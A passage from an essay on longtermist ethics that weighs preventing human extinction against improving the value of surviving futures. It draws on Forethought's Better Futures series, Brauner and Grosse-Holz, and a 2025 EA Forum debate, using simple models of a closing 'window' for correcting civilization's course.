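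Forethought gives an example in which preventing extinction is worth 75 percent less than it first seemed. The example assumes a 50 percent chance that another species would rebuild civilization after human extinction and, if none did, a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our region. Saving humanity would then add a civilization in only one case out of four. In the other three, it would change who the inhabitants are. If the replacements would be as good as humans in expectation, saving humanity adds nothing in those three cases.

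The chances depend on what causes the extinction. According to a footnote in *Better Futures*, the 2025 Forethought series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that includes the essay, the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If no other species on Earth could take over, only aliens could, and the reduction would be 50 percent.

The premise that replacements would be equally good matters even more. MacAskill offers it in keeping with doubts that anyone can predict long-run effects, but he suspects that most readers would expect nonhuman civilizations to be worse. If W is the value of a replacement and there is a 75 percent chance of getting one, preventing extinction is worth V − 0.75W. This is about 38 percent less than V when W is half of V. If W is more than a third larger than V, preventing extinction does harm.

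A short human window can give preventing human extinction a negative value if our replacements' window would be longer. At F = 10 and a half-life of 10 years, humanity's survival is worth 29.5. Suppose the replacements would face the same choices but have a half-life of 50 years, perhaps because they would not be racing one another to build AI. Their civilization would be worth 59.6, and preventing human extinction would be worth 29.5 − 0.75 × 59.6, or about −15. That value rises to about 6 if the replacements' corrected future is worth only 50 to us because their values differ from ours. We know nothing about how long other species keep their windows open, so the possible lack of a race is a weak reason to expect them to do better. Still, evidence that the human window is unusually short weakens the case for preventing extinction in two ways, by lowering V and by making V lower than W.

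If another civilization would replace humanity, survival looks better to pessimists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who thinks space settlement by humans would be bad, and Chris, who thinks it would be good. Both expect other civilizations to share fewer of their values than humanity does. Ana should expect a replacement to be even worse than humanity, so she has a reason to prevent extinction. Chris might expect a replacement to be bad or just less good, which could strengthen or weaken the case for preventing extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that pessimists should change their view considerably and optimists moderately, and that someone torn between the two should end up more favorable to preventing extinction.

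How far Ana should move depends on how likely a replacement is and how bad it would be. If a replacement arrives with probability p, it must be more than 1/p times as bad as humanity for saving humanity to do more good than harm. At 75 percent, it must be more than a third worse, and at 30 percent, more than three times as bad. Two considerations make this condition harder to meet. A species that evolved hundreds of millions of years from now could reach less of the universe, and a civilization with values unrelated to ours might create less of what we hate as well as less of what we love. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include both in their formula but can only guess how large the effects are.

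Extinction caused by AI needs separate treatment because AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilization of their own. MacAskill adds that they would plausibly keep aliens out. The long-run case for preventing this kind of extinction therefore depends almost entirely on whether their civilization would be worse than ours.

### Rescues and smaller catastrophes

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two more reasons for their verdict. One, which Gloor also raises, is that a surviving civilization might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate this effect, using what they call wild guesses. They assume a 20 percent chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving what is bad. They also assume that future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic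 aims as on directly opposed ones. Under these assumptions, survival relieves about twice as much harm as it creates.

The outcome depends on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 10 to 1, survival creates more than twice as much harm as it relieves, and the two balance at 21 to 1. A low ratio is easy to imagine if "altruistic" projects include filling new worlds with life, some of which would suffer badly. The calculation is also an upper limit by their own account, because the universe may contain less suffering than altruists would have the resources to relieve.

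Their remaining reason is that work to prevent extinction has good side effects. A pandemic or nuclear war is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone, so preparing for the worst case also prevents lesser disasters. The survivors of such a disaster might develop AI in a desperate race, or adopt worse values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. They also expect the work to promote peace and coordination, which would make later decisions wiser.

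A short window reduces these benefits less than it reduces option value, because many of them arrive before the window closes. In the model, avoiding an arms race could lower the closing rate, and keeping a free society intact could raise the learning rate. But these benefits are weaker as reasons to focus on extinction, because someone who mainly wants fewer wars or better coordination could work on those directly. They also apply less to AI, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider more likely to cause complete extinction than a catastrophe that people recover from.

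They also consider a case that combines all the attitudes that count against their conclusion: a strong focus on avoiding bad outcomes, little moral uncertainty and unusual values. They judge that even then, targeted work on extinction would look neutral or unexciting rather than harmful, with high uncertainty. The suffering-focused writers they cite are more divided. Gloor tentatively thinks the benefits for stability don't fully make up for raising the cosmic stakes, while the philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty of nature.

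### What a longer window is worth

The formula can also compare different kinds of work. Start with a half-life of 10 years and F = 10, so that survival is worth 29. Any one of these changes would raise that to 41:

- lengthening the half-life from 10 years to 20
- cutting the average wait for learning from 50 years to 26
- improving the average fixed future from 10 to 26

The gain of 12 is as large as the gain from removing 40 percentage points of immediate extinction risk (a one-time risk at the start), since removing each point adds 1 percent of 29. Removing the model's continuing extinction risk of 0.2 percent a year would add only 0.7, because extinction has little time to occur before such a short window closes.

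The exchange rate depends heavily on what people expect from uncorrected futures. For the optimist in the table, doubling the half-life from 10 to 20 years is worth about 2 percentage points of immediate extinction risk. For the person near zero, it is worth 61. If F is −20 and C is 100, survival is worth only 7 and the same doubling adds 16, so it would do more good than preventing certain extinction. The exchange rate also depends on the starting half-life. At F = 10, going from 100 to 200 years is worth only 12 points.

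A longer window also has no value to a civilization that has already died out, so if there is a 20 percent chance of immediate extinction, doubling the half-life helps in only 80 percent of cases. With a half-life of 10 years and F = 10, doubling the half-life is worth more than eliminating the immediate risk only if that risk is below 29 percent.

In this example, removing one percentage point of immediate extinction risk does as much good as lengthening the half-life by about ten weeks. Nobody has measured how much money or effort either would take, so the comparison can't settle what people should work on. Some work on preventing extinction has a concrete target, such as detecting new pathogens early, and its results may be easier to judge. A constitution designed to keep power divided might lengthen the window by decades or not at all, and people might not find out which until long afterward.

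### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill makes a similar comparison that doesn't depend on how long civilization stays correctable. He calls the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century "Surviving", and the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss "Flourishing". Multiplying them gives the expected value of the future. For illustration, he puts Surviving at 80 percent and Flourishing at 10 percent of the best feasible future, which he says is close to his own view.

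If Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, raising Surviving to 100 percent would add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Raising Flourishing to 100 percent would add 80 percent of 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. If Surviving is 99 percent and Flourishing is 1 percent, raising Flourishing to 100 percent would add about 9,800 times as much value as raising Surviving to 100 percent.

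In a LessWrong reply in the discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill notes that Flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk to survival this century is below 90 percent, but that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. With Flourishing at 10 percent, it is 9 times as large a problem as survival when the risk is 50 percent, but only 2.25 times as large when the risk is 80 percent.

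MacAskill also uses the economist Philip Trammell's argument that a world that narrowly avoids extinction is probably less coordinated than average, so its future is probably worse. Its window is probably shorter too. Suppose half of all worlds have a 5 percent risk of immediate extinction and a half-life of 50 years, while the other half have a 35 percent risk and a half-life of 10 years. At F = 10, the average world is worth 45 if it survives, but the average world that prevention saves is worth only 33.

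In the two-factor model, Forethought assumes that Flourishing is positive, so raising the chance of survival does good. If Flourishing were negative, as a pessimist might believe, raising that chance would do harm. Survival also means more than avoiding extinction, since MacAskill counts an AI takeover that leaves a nearly worthless future as a failure to survive.

He gives work on Flourishing roughly the same priority as preventing extinction, not a higher one. He considers Flourishing the larger and more neglected problem but probably the harder one to influence, and he calls this difficulty the strongest argument against his view. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and it describes its own proposals as only potential ones. Proposals in the series include preventing extreme concentrations of power,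 giving AI reflective values, and making better decisions about space and the rights of digital beings.

Several of these would also lengthen the window. MacAskill's larger goal is "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. He suggests that it would have very little existential risk, many moral viewpoints and many futures still open. Work toward viatopia therefore strengthens the option value argument by providing the time that the argument assumes.

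### Should survival come first?

From March 17 to 23, 2025, users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, debated whether extra work does more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures in which "we" survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*). The organizers' wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, without a written tally. Any user could vote, so the reasons people gave are more informative than the count would be.

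The wording also makes the vote hard to interpret. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), a footnote defines "our" as covering all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. If an AI killed every human and then built its own civilization, that would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety would therefore count as improving the future. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century, in this sense, at far below 1 percent. Another user, William Kiely, ignored the footnote and voted for reducing extinction.

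Many who favored survival called it more tractable, and Matt Boyd also called it a necessary precondition. The user niplav argued that avoiding extinction lets our descendants work out what is best and do it, whereas attempts to improve the future may lock in today's values. Tremlett had a similar worry, since visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad now. Thibaud Veron expected plenty of people to have time to take care of humanity's future once it was safe.

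That last reply assumes a long window. If the window's half-life is 10 years and people spend the first 20 on survival alone, there is a 25 percent chance that they can still correct their course after that. Robi Rahman argued for survival first because some new technologies will be most dangerous soon after their invention, leaving more time for other work later. But he added that superintelligent AI might also settle society's values in that same early period. If so, people would need to work on survival and on correcting their course at the same time.

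On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, though many decisions could effectively fix its direction. Nick Laing doubted that efforts to shape the future last, and expected present work on politics or economics to have almost no effect after 20 years. A short window would weaken Laing's objection, because lock-in could make today's influence permanent before it faded, though it could also make today's mistakes permanent.

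Some participants rejected the choice between the two goals. One post argued that few projects affect only one of them, and another that work serving both has more leverage on the future than work that only improves the future. For example, an agreement between rival powers not to race for superintelligence could reduce the risk of war and give people more time to correct their course. Whether such an agreement would hold matters more than how many years of half-life a given reduction in extinction risk is worth.

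### Can anyone know?

A more basic objection is that nobody can say whether keeping options open makes the very long run better or worse. Philosophers call this cluelessness. The argument that survival is good because it preserves choices assumes that people will eventually use those choices to increase well-being across the universe, including for beings who have no say. They might instead use them to spread suffering. Arguments on both sides rest on judgments that are hard to defend, and it isn't obvious that the errors cancel out. During the debate week, David Mathers answered "I genuinely have no idea", and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial, altruistic point of view.

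One reply is that preserving people's ability to solve problems is a sensible rule when consequences are unknowable. But defenders of the rule must explain why it should favor humanity's abilities in particular. If the reason is that people will do more good than harm, the original question is still unanswered. If the reason is that human agency matters for its own sake, the argument is no longer impartial between everyone humanity might affect. A person could instead set long-run effects aside and act on nearer ones. That approach would still support preventing extinction, which would save billions of people now alive, but it might support helping animals even more.

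Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument from preferences is another reply. If agents are more likely to aim at what we value than at its opposite, we have at least some reason to favor preventing extinction. But the argument depends on the assumption that accidental harm won't outweigh intended good, which is the kind of judgment the objection casts doubt on.

MacAskill replies that people who say we can't predict which civilizations will be better are often inconsistent. They make an exception for extinction, because an empty universe seems easy to compare with an inhabited one. But another civilization may replace ours after extinction, and after an AI takeover the AI systems would probably build one of their own. Anyone who thinks a future run by AI would be worse than one run by humans has already judged the quality of very distant futures, so it would be arbitrary for them to refuse to compare,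 say, a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. The uncertainty remains, but it affects work on extinction about as much as work on the quality of the future.

A long window would help more than any of these replies. Suppose a corrected future is worth 100, while a fixed one could be worth anything from −100 to 100 and we don't know which. At a half-life of 200 years, survival is worth between 65 and 92, so it is good whatever a fixed future is worth. At a half-life of 10 years, survival is worth between −54 and 98, so whether it is good depends on the unknown value of a fixed future. This calculation assumes that later people would correct toward something good, so a longer window offers no such reassurance to someone who doubts that too.

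### What the critics recommend

The main critics of the option value argument, as in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, ask only for more effort to improve the futures that follow survival. They don't treat doubts about the value of survival as a reason to make extinction more likely.

Even someone with a downside-focused view has strong reasons for that restraint. Trying to bring about extinction would mean harming and deceiving people, and would betray everyone with different values. It could easily cause a war or collapse that left survivors with worse institutions. It would also discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Extinction would be permanent, yet the estimates behind a negative verdict are fragile. In the table, raising the half-life from 50 years to 70 reverses the downside-focused person's conclusion.

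Choosing not to work on extinction risk is different from increasing it. People who doubt that survival is good can leave that work to others and instead try to prevent the worst futures or make AI systems and governments easier to correct. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who disagree with the critics about the value of preventing extinction, give similar advice to people with very downside-focused views. For everyone else, they recommend a mix of work, with reducing extinction risk as a key part because the risks are urgent and people already have reasonable ideas for reducing them. They add that work on values could be just as urgent if humanity soon becomes able to preserve its goals permanently.
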